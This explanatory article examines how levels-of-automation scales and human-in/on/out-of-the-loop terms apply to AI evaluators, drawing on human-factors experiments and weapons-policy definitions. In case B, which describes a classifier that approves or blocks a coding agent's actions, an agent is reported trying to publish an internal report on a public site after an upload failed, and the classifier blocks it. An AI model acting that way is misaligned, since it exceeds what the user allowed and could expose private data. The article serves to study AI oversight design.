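# Levels of automation and human-in-the-loop schemes applied to AI evaluators

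## What an AI evaluator does and what the four schemes classify

An AI evaluator, or AI judge, is an AI model that assesses the output or conduct of another model or a person and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a ranking, a label, or an approval or refusal. Many evaluators are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and researchers usually call using them this way "LLM-as-a-judge".

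Engineers turned to AI evaluators when older scoring methods stopped working well. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) trace the change to models that write open-ended text. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text, often fail to capture fluency, coherence and creativity. Human raters notice these qualities but are slow and expensive.

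People were asking how much of a judgment to leave to a machine long before AI evaluators existed. Engineers, arms-control campaigners, medical regulators and EU legislators have each had a scheme for answering that question, and people now apply those schemes to AI evaluators.

In 2026, AI evaluators do at least four kinds of work. The most familiar is scoring benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but free-text answers need a reader. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes how HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions, uses a grader model with a separate rubric for each item. Some teams replace the single grader with a jury of three or more models, then take a majority vote on yes-or-no questions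 or average the scores.

Evaluators are also used in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and an evaluator's score can be that reward. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning and benchmarking among the areas where AI judges have become popular. In reinforcement learning, the verdicts are usually used to update the model without anyone reading them individually.

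Evaluators also approve or refuse the actions of AI agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and use websites on someone's behalf. They mark people's work too. For example, Singapore's education ministry has a tool called Markly that helps teachers give detailed feedback on essays. It began with geography, and English, history and social studies are to follow (Tushara, 2026, *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*).

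Researchers define the term differently. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes an "LLM-as-evaluator", which judges text that another model produced, from an "LLM-as-annotator", which labels text that no model wrote. A model that marks a student's essay would be an annotator under this distinction. It is still an AI evaluator in the sense above, because the mark is a verdict on a person's work.

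### The steps of a verdict

A verdict takes several steps, and a single small example contains all of them. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 judge models with a measure of answer accuracy from Ragas, a software library. People set the criteria first. An answer is good to the extent that it matches a reference answer, and the judge may give 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for an exact match. The judge model then reads the material, which consists of a user's question, the answer some other system gave, and the reference. It compares the two answers and returns one of the three numbers. The procedure runs twice with the texts in a different order, since the position of a text in the prompt can sway a judge. Each score $S_i$ is divided by 4, and the average of the two is the verdict:

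$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{4} + \frac{S_2}{4}\right), \qquad S_i \in \{0, 2, 4\}$$

If one pass gives 4 and the other gives 2, the answer scores 0.75.

A person or another program then uses the 0.75. Han and colleagues only compared such scores with the marks three human experts gave each answer, so no individual score was used for anything else. A developer could average the scores over a few thousand questions and use the result to choose a product. A training run could use each score as a reward.

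Li and colleagues describe AI evaluation in general as a function whose inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item being assessed, and any reference material. Its outputs are the result, an explanation, and feedback on how to improve the item. The evaluator can be one model, several models, or models working alongside human raters.

Whoever picks the evaluation format influences the outcome. A judge can score items one at a time, compare them in pairs, or rank a whole list, and these methods do not always agree. Li and colleagues point out that a model may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then fail to pick A when comparing the two side by side.

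The function's final output is the verdict. The same is true of the more compact definition from Al Masoud and colleagues, in which a judge is a function from samples and a context to an evaluation. Neither definition covers what happens to the verdict next, though having a machine produce a score that a researcher files away is very different from having it produce one that stops a command.

"Letting a machine judge" can mean handing over any one of these steps and keeping the others. For example, people can hand over only the first step, setting the criteria. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* describes a tool that drafts questions and topics an educator can use to assess whether a student is ready for a course. The tool helps to set the criteria, but the educator still does the judging. People can also hand over more of this step than they realise. If they tell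 a model to mark essays "for quality" without giving it a rubric, the model has to decide what counts as quality.

Reading can also be the only automated step, as when software turns scanned documents into searchable text and a person does the rest. Most people who talk about AI judges have the comparison step in mind, and that step can be partly automated too. *AI与人* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a Cambridge-led study in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google marked 761 undergraduate papers from three British universities. The models' marks matched the human examiners' degree class only about half the time. The study's report recommends that humans always set the final grade, with AI as a "second pair of eyes" that looks for errors or picks out papers where its mark and the human's differ widely.

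Suppose a university uses a model to mark essays, and the model gives one essay 62. The university might show that mark to the examiner only after she has entered her own, show it to her beforehand as a suggestion, or write it straight into the student's record. The model, the essay and the criteria are the same in all three arrangements, but the university hands over a different amount of judgment in each.

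### What the four schemes sort

Levels of automation are scales that classify how a person and a computer divide a task. They date back to the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. The scales run from the human doing the whole task to the machine doing all of it, with levels in between, such as the machine suggesting options and the human choosing one.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a human's role when a verdict takes effect. A human in the loop must approve the verdict first, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human out of the loop does neither.

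The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, sorts medical software into four categories based on what its output is for and how serious the patient's condition is.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems by the purpose their provider intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that purpose alone determines whether a system falls under one of the sensitive uses the law lists, so adding a human to the process does not remove it from the list.

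None of the four schemes was designed for AI systems that evaluate other AI systems. Sheridan and Verplank wrote theirs for undersea vehicles that a person steers remotely. The loop vocabulary spread through the debate over autonomous weapons, and the IMDRF categories concern patients. The AI Act is the only law among the four, and its rules for listed high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timetable briefing, *AI Act* (2025). For the listed uses, the Act is also concerned with harm to people, or in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 6* page, to the "health, safety or fundamental rights of natural persons". A model that grades another model's answers can harm someone, but only indirectly.

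Writing about AI evaluators still uses the schemes' vocabulary. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article about Anthropic's coding agent, Vorwerck (2026) writes that reviewing every command "keeps a human in the loop" and presents an AI classifier as the solution once that review becomes a bottleneck.

### Six judgments

The six cases that follow, lettered A to F for reference, differ in what the machine assesses and in what happens after the verdict.

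**Case A: choosing a model for release.** In this hypothetical, simplified use of benchmark scoring, a developer has two candidate models and will release one. An AI evaluator scores both models' answers to the same questions, much as in the accuracy measure above, and the developer releases the model with the higher average score. No single answer affects the choice much, and the people affected by the choice are those who later use the released model.

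**Case B: approving an agent's actions.** A classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into classes) allows or blocks each action an AI agent tries to take. Coding agents already work this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several of its plans would send each action to a classifier instead of asking the user. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user got a prompt. People still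 set some of the criteria. An organisation can list the code repositories and domains it trusts, and Anthropic applies the user's own "deny" and "ask" rules before the classifier runs.

**Case C: grading an exam.** A model reads a student's exam answers, applies the marking criteria and returns a grade that counts towards the final result. People would say "the AI graded the exam" whether or not a teacher had to confirm the grade.

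**Case D: clearing normal chest X-rays.** Oxipit's ChestLink software analyses adult chest X-rays to find those with no abnormalities. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, it reports and signs off these normal studies without a radiologist reading them, and sends all the others to radiologists in order of priority. This case is a borderline fit for the definition because an X-ray shows a body, not someone's work or conduct, but the software does give a verdict that a radiologist would otherwise give.

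Somebody still has to decide how cautious the software should be. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that tuned such systems to catch more than 99% of abnormal images. At that setting, specificity was only 28% to 67%, so between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal images still went to a person. There is also no standard definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. Oxipit has a European certificate for autonomous use, but British medical radiation rules require a human to sign the report, so British hospitals cannot lawfully use the software this way.

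**Case E: checking a teacher's finished grading.** A tool compares a teacher's grades with that teacher's earlier pattern and flags departures from it. In the European Commission's example, an instructor who has always given high grades on an assignment gives low ones to a group of students who did it the same way. A human assessor then investigates the flag and decides whether to change anything. The tool evaluates the teacher, but the students' grades may change as a result.

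**Case F: sorting transcripts for a reviewer.** A model labels each transcript in a large set, such as records of an AI agent's sessions, "useful" or "less useful" before a human reviewer starts reading. The labels come from the European Commission's draft guidelines, which discuss software that sorts material this way for a human assessor. The reviewer makes every finding and can open any transcript, but with thousands of transcripts and a week to work, she may never get to the ones labeled "less useful".

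## 1978 to 2020: Levels of automation and the experiments that tested them

The levels of automation are the oldest of the four schemes. Sheridan and Verplank drew them up in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) while reviewing how people operate the mechanical arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. An operator can drive such an arm joint by joint, or tell a computer to pick up an object and let it work out the movements. Most practical arrangements fall between those two, and Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possibilities on a ten-level scale.

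The list applies to one decision at a time, so a vehicle as a whole has no level. For example, its computer might close the gripper without asking anyone but need the operator's permission to surface.

### The ten levels

| Level (1978) | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most carries out what the person has chosen | Finds the options, picks one and hands it over |
| 2 | Finds the options | Picks one and starts it |
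| 3 | Finds the options and suggests one | Picks one, not necessarily the suggestion, and starts it |
| 4 | Picks an action | Carries it out or doesn't |
| 5 | Picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Picks an action, announces it, and goes ahead unless the person objects | Has time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Finds out afterwards |
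| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if the person asks | Finds out by asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | Finds out only if the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Has no part |

The steps between levels are uneven. Going from level 2 to level 3, the operator only gains advice. Going from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens if she doesn't respond: the system does nothing at level 5 but carries out the action at level 6. In later terminology, there is a human in the loop up to level 5. At level 7 she can no longer prevent the action, and from level 8 on she may never learn what happened.

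Most people have seen a shortened version of the scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) printed with one line per level in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Later reviews, such as MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, reprint that table. The 1978 original listed the human's and the computer's functions side by side for each level: who asks for the options, who gets them, who selects one, who approves it, who starts the action and who tells whom about it. The short table keeps little besides the computer's functions. At level 1, the person makes every decision and takes every action. From level 2 on, the lines describe what the computer does and mention the person mainly as someone who approves, vetoes or receives a report, so a reader can't tell how much work the person still has to do.

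The numbering also changed. In the 1978 list, the computer first singles out one option at level 3, whereas in the 2000 table it narrows the options to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. In the version on PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, the computer suggests options at level 3 and proposes one of them at level 4, while the version on Designing Buildings, a construction-industry site, opens much like the 1978 list. Anyone who cites a level should probably quote its wording too, because "the AI judge works at level 4" could mean either that the judge recommends a verdict and the person chooses freely, or that it picks one and the person can only accept or reject it.

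The FAA, the American aviation authority, adopted the scale in its 2003 design standard, which contains a table of levels running from high to low. The standard also sets rules that apply at every level. An automated system must not remove the user from the command role, because the user is responsible for the task and because automation fails. The user should be able to override the system, except where there is no time for her to decide. Designers may automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing the user's involvement or her situation awareness, which is her grasp of what is going on. Several experiments suggest that designers will find this last condition hard to meet.

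### Four stages, each with its own level

A scale that covers only the decision leaves out the work that comes before it. A computer may do much of the gathering and analysis of information, then leave the choice to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out) and gave each stage its own level of automation.

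In a hospital, a monitor that alerts a nurse to an abnormal heart rate acquires information. Software that combines several symptoms into a diagnosis analyses information. A program that recommends a drug selects a decision, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug carries out that decision. The level of automation can vary more or less independently across these four functions, so a doctor can accept a fully automated diagnosis and then choose the treatment without help from software.

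The ten levels apply only to the decision stage. For the other stages, the 2000 paper gives examples on a continuum from low to high automation. In the information acquisition stage, software that highlights some items and leaves the rest in view ranks lower than software that filters, because a filter can hide the original data from the person. In the analysis stage, projecting one quantity into the future is fairly low, and combining several quantities into a single value is higher.

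A designer first proposes a level of automation for each stage. The primary test is how that level would affect the people involved, including whether it would reduce their workload and whether they would lose track of the situation, stop checking the machine, or forget how to do the task themselves. If the effects look bad, she tries another level. Once a level passes, she applies the secondary tests, which include how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do. Parasuraman and colleagues treat the risk of a decision as the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. An evaluator that gets one answer in fifty wrong does little harm to a benchmark average, provided the errors don't all favour the same model, but the same error rate would be alarming in a system that approves bank transfers.

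For high-risk decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues accept high levels of automation in gathering and analysing information, as long as the system is reliable. At the decision stage, they advise that the computer should do no more than suggest a preferred option. In their air traffic control example, where two converging aircraft may have other traffic close by, the computer can propose manoeuvres, but the controller chooses. If a designer automates a risky decision more heavily anyway, they recommend leaving part of the action to a person, who can then review the decision before it is carried out.

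They also state that their model does not prescribe what should and should not be automated in a given system. This seems slightly at odds with a ceiling for high-risk decisions. The two are consistent if the ceiling is one result of applying the tests to what researchers knew about controllers in 2000, and could change with other evidence. But the tests have no weights, so the model does not settle how to trade one against another. If a higher level of automation halved a reviewer's workload but made her slightly worse at noticing errors, two careful designers could disagree about whether to use it.

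### Case A, stage by stage

In case A, a developer uses an AI evaluator's average scores to choose which of two models to release.

Acquisition is highly automated. People chose the test questions, but a program runs both models and passes every answer to the evaluator. Analysis is also highly automated. The evaluator turns each answer into a number, and another program averages thousands of these numbers into one value per model, which is about as far as combining information can go. The action stage has a low level of automation because a person releases the model.

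That leaves the decision stage, where the description of case A lacks the detail needed to assign a single level. If the developer weighs the two averages against price and speed before deciding, the averages serve as a suggestion, which is level 4 in the 2000 table. If the company's software prepares the release of the higher-scoring model and she only has to confirm it, that is level 5. If a script releases that model by itself and sends her a message, that is level 7, and the action stage is automated as well.

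When an evaluator reports one average score for each of two candidate models, it's hard to see how that differs from naming a winner, even if nobody asked it which model to release. The argument that it only provided analysis would be convincing if it had reported twenty measures per model.

Now suppose the developer adds a reviewer who reads a sample of the answers and gives each one its final mark. The decision in question is now a different one, namely what mark a single answer gets. The developer has a design choice to make about the reviewer's screen. It can show the evaluator's 0.75 above the answer from the start, or it can hide the score until the reviewer has entered a mark of her own. The levels in the 2000 wording come out like this:

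| Stage | She sees the score before reading | She sees the score after entering her own mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High, but she has also done her own analysis |
| Selecting a decision (the mark) | Level 4: the computer suggests one | Level 1 for her own mark, level 4 if she may then revise it |
| Carrying it out (recording the mark) | Low | Low |

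Only the decision stage changes level between the two columns. The evaluator, its prompt and its score are the same in both. If the developer also locks the reviewer's first mark, the decision stage stays at level 1 throughout, and the evaluator's score is useful mainly for finding answers on which the reviewer and the evaluator disagree. The level of the release decision doesn't change, because the developer still chooses between two averages.

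The short table doesn't record whether the human or the computer judges first. Someone using it could reasonably classify both designs as level 4, since in both the computer suggests one alternative to the human. The 1978 layout does better because anyone filling in its columns has to write down who selects and who approves. Later experiments with people reviewing AI advice examined whether the order changes the marks.

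### What happens to people when the automation fails

Applying the primary test in the 2000 model requires knowing how a given level of automation affects people. Researchers had worried about these effects since the early 1980s, at first without much data.

Most of the later experiments were designed to test an argument Bainbridge made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, whose remaining jobs are to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Operators who no longer run the plant day to day also lose the skills they need to take over, even though they will probably have to do so in the hardest situations.

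Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies closely to AI evaluators. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, then asks a person to check that those decisions are correct. The person can't redo the computer's reasoning in the time available, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Someone supervising a model that grades ten thousand answers an hour is in the same position. Bainbridge argued from experience with process control and didn't measure how large any of the effects are.

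In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people who rely on automation have trouble taking over when it fails. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The five conditions ranged from no help to full automation. In between, the system gave recommendations or made decisions that the person could approve or veto. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without help, and those at the intermediate levels fell in between. The full-automation group also understood the situation less well, although they had the same information. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the harm came from the shift from active to passive work, and that an intermediate level of automation might keep people engaged.

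The next large experiment, by Endsley and Kaber (1999), complicated this. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a scale that divides four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) between person and computer. Thirty people used it in a simulated control task with occasional failures. Automating implementation helped most during normal operation but hurt recovery most when the system failed. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, although one would expect this to be the dangerous part to automate. Having the person and the computer generate options together worked less well than leaving it to either alone. The effect of an intermediate level of automation therefore depends a good deal on which functions the person keeps.

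Pilots seem to do better when they keep the final step. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual flight with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also made that decision. Tracking errors were larger in manual flight than with either kind of automation. But pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full, and the study therefore recommends that pilots keep control of the release.

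Experiments like these tend to be small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis, which remains the evidence that both sides of the later dispute argue about.

To combine such different tasks, Onnasch and colleagues needed a common measure of "more automation". They called it the degree of automation and defined it by rank. All else being equal, a higher level within a stage is more automation, and so is a later stage, and so is any combination of the two. They then ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied if the difference wasn't statistically significant, and computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings:

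$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N_x N_y}}$$

Here $C$ counts the pairs of conditions in which more automation went with a higher result, and $D$ counts the pairs in which it went with a lower one. $N_x$ counts the pairs that differ in automation, and $N_y$ counts the pairs that differ in result. In an experiment with three levels of automation, where the manual condition has the lowest result and the other two tie, $C = 2$, $D = 0$, $N_x = 3$ and $N_y = 2$, so $\tau = 2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.82$. A value of 1 means that every increase in automation brought a significant improvement, but $\tau$ doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

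The averages across experiments were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation improves performance while it works, but makes it worse once the automation fails. The meta-analysis compares this to trees felled by a lumberjack, which fall farther the taller they are. The clearest single example is an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm, much like the machines Sheridan and Verplank had studied, in routine and abnormal scenarios. With every increase in automation, the operators' routine performance improved (scored +1 in the meta-analysis), while their workload and situation awareness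 fell (−1 each).

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the trade-off gets worse, and found one between automation that analyses information and automation that selects a decision. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The suggested explanation is that people keep their understanding of the situation up to date when they choose actions themselves. The practical advice is to keep people at least partly involved in choosing wherever taking over from a failed machine matters.

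If this holds for AI evaluators, it separates two kinds that look very similar. A judge that returns a score to someone who then decides is on the analysis side, while one that returns "approve" or "refuse" is on the decision side, even if the model and prompt are otherwise the same.

However, the −0.90 behind this boundary is the average of only two taus, −0.82 and −1, because only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. Onnasch and the same senior colleague, Dietrich Manzey, worked on both. The meta-analysis describes the comparison as post hoc, made after seeing the main results. The boundary is plausible and fits the theory, but two experiments from one group aren't enough to justify a design rule for every kind of automation.

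These experiments also differ from AI evaluation in the kind of failure they tested. "Failure" in the table's second row means a complete breakdown in which the automation stops, the operator knows it has stopped, and she does the task by hand. AI judges can break down like this, for example when a service goes offline, but a judge that keeps returning verdicts, some of them wrong, is usually more worrying. The meta-analysis did count the mistakes people make by following bad advice or by missing what the machine failed to flag, but it combined them with questionnaires and other measures under situation awareness. The average effect on situation awareness was a modest −0.29, and four of the eleven experiments found no effect.

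The ranking method also cannot make some comparisons that designers of evaluators need. For example, one company's AI judge might analyse every transcript in depth but leave all decisions to staff, while another company's crude keyword filter blocks messages on its own. The three ranking rules do not determine which company has automated more, because the first has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage and the second has a lower level at a later stage. None of the 18 experiments made a comparison of this kind.

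The meta-analysis also gave some reason to doubt Endsley and Kiris's hope for intermediate levels of automation. Each increase in automation seems to bring both more benefit and more risk, so no level offers the benefits without added risk. This evidence suggests that designers can sometimes meet the FAA's condition that automation should improve performance without reducing situation awareness, but can't count on doing so.

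### Do the levels predict anything?

Part of the profession had lost patience with the levels before the meta-analysis came out. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the military's use of autonomous systems in 2012 and wrote that treating levels of autonomy as "a scientific grounding for a developmental roadmap has been unproductive". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes this passage, along with Sheridan's own remark in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

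The board's complaint was about planning. A military that aims to reach level 8 by a certain year has a target that leaves out what the machine is for and who has to work with it. The levels could still be useful for understanding human performance, and a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* took up that question. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment with Endsley. Kaber admitted that results from individual experiments conflict and that the models predict imprecisely. He still wanted to keep the models and make them finer-grained, arguing that they are handy and that human factors researchers have nothing better to give designers.

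Kaber had warned against discarding what was useful in levels-of-automation models along with their flaws. Jamieson and Skraaning replied, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that a model that predicts poorly can't be very useful, and that having no replacement is no reason to keep a theory that fails. In years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, they had found that such models rarely predicted what happened. They added that the approach was by then 65 years old, counting from the first lists of what people and machines each do better.

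Their main evidence is a second look at the 18 experiments. Students were the participants in all but four. Jamieson and Skraaning pulled out those four and added a study of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. A dash marks what an experiment didn't measure:

| Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
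|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own speciality | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

These results do not show the pattern from the student experiments. Only the airline pilots did better with more automation, and one group did worse. Automation had a large positive effect on the nuclear operators' situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack comparison predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning grant that the levels predict something about simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

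The table gives good reason to doubt that the student results carry over to experts, but it can't show that experts are safe when automation fails. Only one of the five groups was tested after a breakdown, the measure that matters most for the lumberjack effect. In that experiment, air traffic controllers' performance after the breakdown didn't depend on the degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues had checked whether expertise changed the trade-off and reported that it didn't, but they had too few expert studies to detect much.

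The evidence that applies to an AI evaluator depends on the expertise of the person working with it. A radiologist or an experienced teacher resembles the nuclear operators, while a contractor who has just learned the rubric and is confirming an AI judge's labels is much closer to the students.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe attempts to use the levels in practice. Several airlines at first had policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy, but after some experience in training and operation they concluded that the hierarchy didn't exist. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off independently, and the combinations can't be ranked from less to more automation. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a workshop of petroleum engineers in 2014,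 the chief software architect of a group at the oilfield company Schlumberger went through two versions of the levels, which a technical section on drilling automation had been considering for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody did.

Kaber cited the car industry as a counterexample, since the engineering society SAE had adopted six levels of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that SAE got a tidy scale partly by excluding automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both take over some of the driving.

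Systems built around AI evaluators soon have the same problem as the airlines. The classifier in case B decides alone most of the time, but the user's own rules come before it, and after repeated blocks the decisions go back to her. A single level for the whole product would mean very little, so it makes sense to ask for the level of one decision at one moment, as Sheridan and Verplank did.

On the other side, Wickens, who developed the 2000 model with two others, argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. This is a modest defence because it leaves Kaber's other concerns unanswered.

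### Replacing the levels

Hoffman, Jonker and colleagues had argued before the special issue that levels of autonomy are an incomplete model for designing human-machine teams, largely because they neglect interdependence, meaning what each side needs from the other while they work. In 2017, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich brought this argument into the dispute with Kaber. They proposed that, instead of choosing a level, designers go through a task step by step and write down who can do each part, who can help, and what each side must be able to see, predict and direct in the other's work.

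The objection is a strong one for evaluators. If a judge gives an essay 62 and a teacher decides on the final grade, that is level 4 in the 2000 table. It is level 4 whether the screen shows only the number or also marks the two paragraphs that lost the student points and names the criterion for each. The teacher can check the marked-up score in a minute, but she has to grade the essay herself to check the number alone. This difference may well matter more to the quality of the final grade than moving up or down a level on the ten-point scale.

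Unlike levels, the dependency charts in this approach cannot be ranked from lower to higher, so a regulator who wants to require human approval above some threshold has no scale on which to set it. This may be why rules and standards keep using levels even after researchers have criticised them.

Shneiderman thinks Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels led designers to believe that more automation must mean less human control. His alternative keeps the ordering but uses two scales instead of one, with automation on one axis and human control on the other, so a system can be high on both. Digital cameras, for example, do a great deal automatically, but their users still feel that they are taking the picture. Airbags and pacemakers are high in automation and low in control because there is no time for anyone to step in. A mousetrap is low in both, while playing the piano is high in control and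 low in automation, which is how people want it.

Too much automation or too much human control can kill people. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers were so sure it couldn't fail that they left it out of the user manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. To guard against excessive human control, trains have systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast, and a jet's reverse thrusters won't engage until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

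The critics of levels of automation also disagree with one another. Johnson and Bradshaw want machines to become more like teammates. Shneiderman rejects this outright and says computers should support people's work while people remain clearly responsible.

For case A, the two-axis view suggests an improvement other than adding a reviewer. The evaluator could still score every answer, while the developer gets tools to change the rubric and rescore everything, inspect the questions where the two models differ most, and check whether the ranking holds if she leaves out one topic. This would increase her control without reducing automation. The system's place on the ten-level scale would barely change, because she would still make the decision after the machine suggests one.

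For a single decision, though, Sheridan and Verplank's trade-off is more or less true by definition, because an action either waits for a person's approval or doesn't. Shneiderman's point works for whole systems, which involve many decisions. A person can give up decisions about individual verdicts and keep those about the criteria behind them. It is hard to say whether that person then has "high control", since Shneiderman doesn't offer a way to measure it, and a company could claim both high automation and high control for any evaluator with enough settings.

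## 2012 to 2026: Human in, on and out of the loop

In public debates about automation, people usually talk about a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, and rarely cite a ten-level table. Arms-control campaigners gave these phrases fairly precise meanings in 2012. Civilian policymakers later borrowed the phrases and changed some of the meanings, so the same AI evaluator can count as supervised under one definition and unsupervised under another.

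### The weapons debate

Campaigners for a ban on fully autonomous weapons had to define the term. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three types by how much humans are involved in their actions. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, under an operator who "can override the robots' actions". A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input.

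All three definitions are about selecting and attacking a target, so the engineers who built the weapon and the general who sent it into battle don't count as humans in the loop.

Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the Pentagon issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which uses different terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matches the two sets of terms. The directive's "semi-autonomous" weapon attacks only targets, or types of target, that a human operator has selected, so it roughly corresponds to a weapon with a human in the loop. Its "human-supervised autonomous" weapon has a human on the loop. An "autonomous" weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted the definition at the time. This category includes both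 out-of-the-loop and human-supervised weapons.

A weapon that a supervisor can stop therefore falls outside the class that most worries Human Rights Watch, but the Pentagon still calls it autonomous. The Pentagon's term depends on what the weapon can do without a person, while Human Rights Watch classifies weapons by how much control a person has over them.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a 2016 count in which more than thirty countries already had air, rocket and missile defences with a human-supervised autonomous mode. None of the definitions sets a minimum time for the override, so an operator is on the loop whether they have four seconds or ten minutes to stop an interceptor.

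The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. In 2018 the US government said at United Nations talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling each attack. A commander who switches on a missile battery for one night in one area has exercised judgment in this sense. If nobody looks at the individual targets, Human Rights Watch would say the human is out of the loop.

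In its directive, the U.S. Department of Defense asks for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that acts "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The new definition omits the word "human". This was probably just editing, since the department's official notice, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), describes the core of the directive as unchanged, but the omission looks ominous now that software operates other software.

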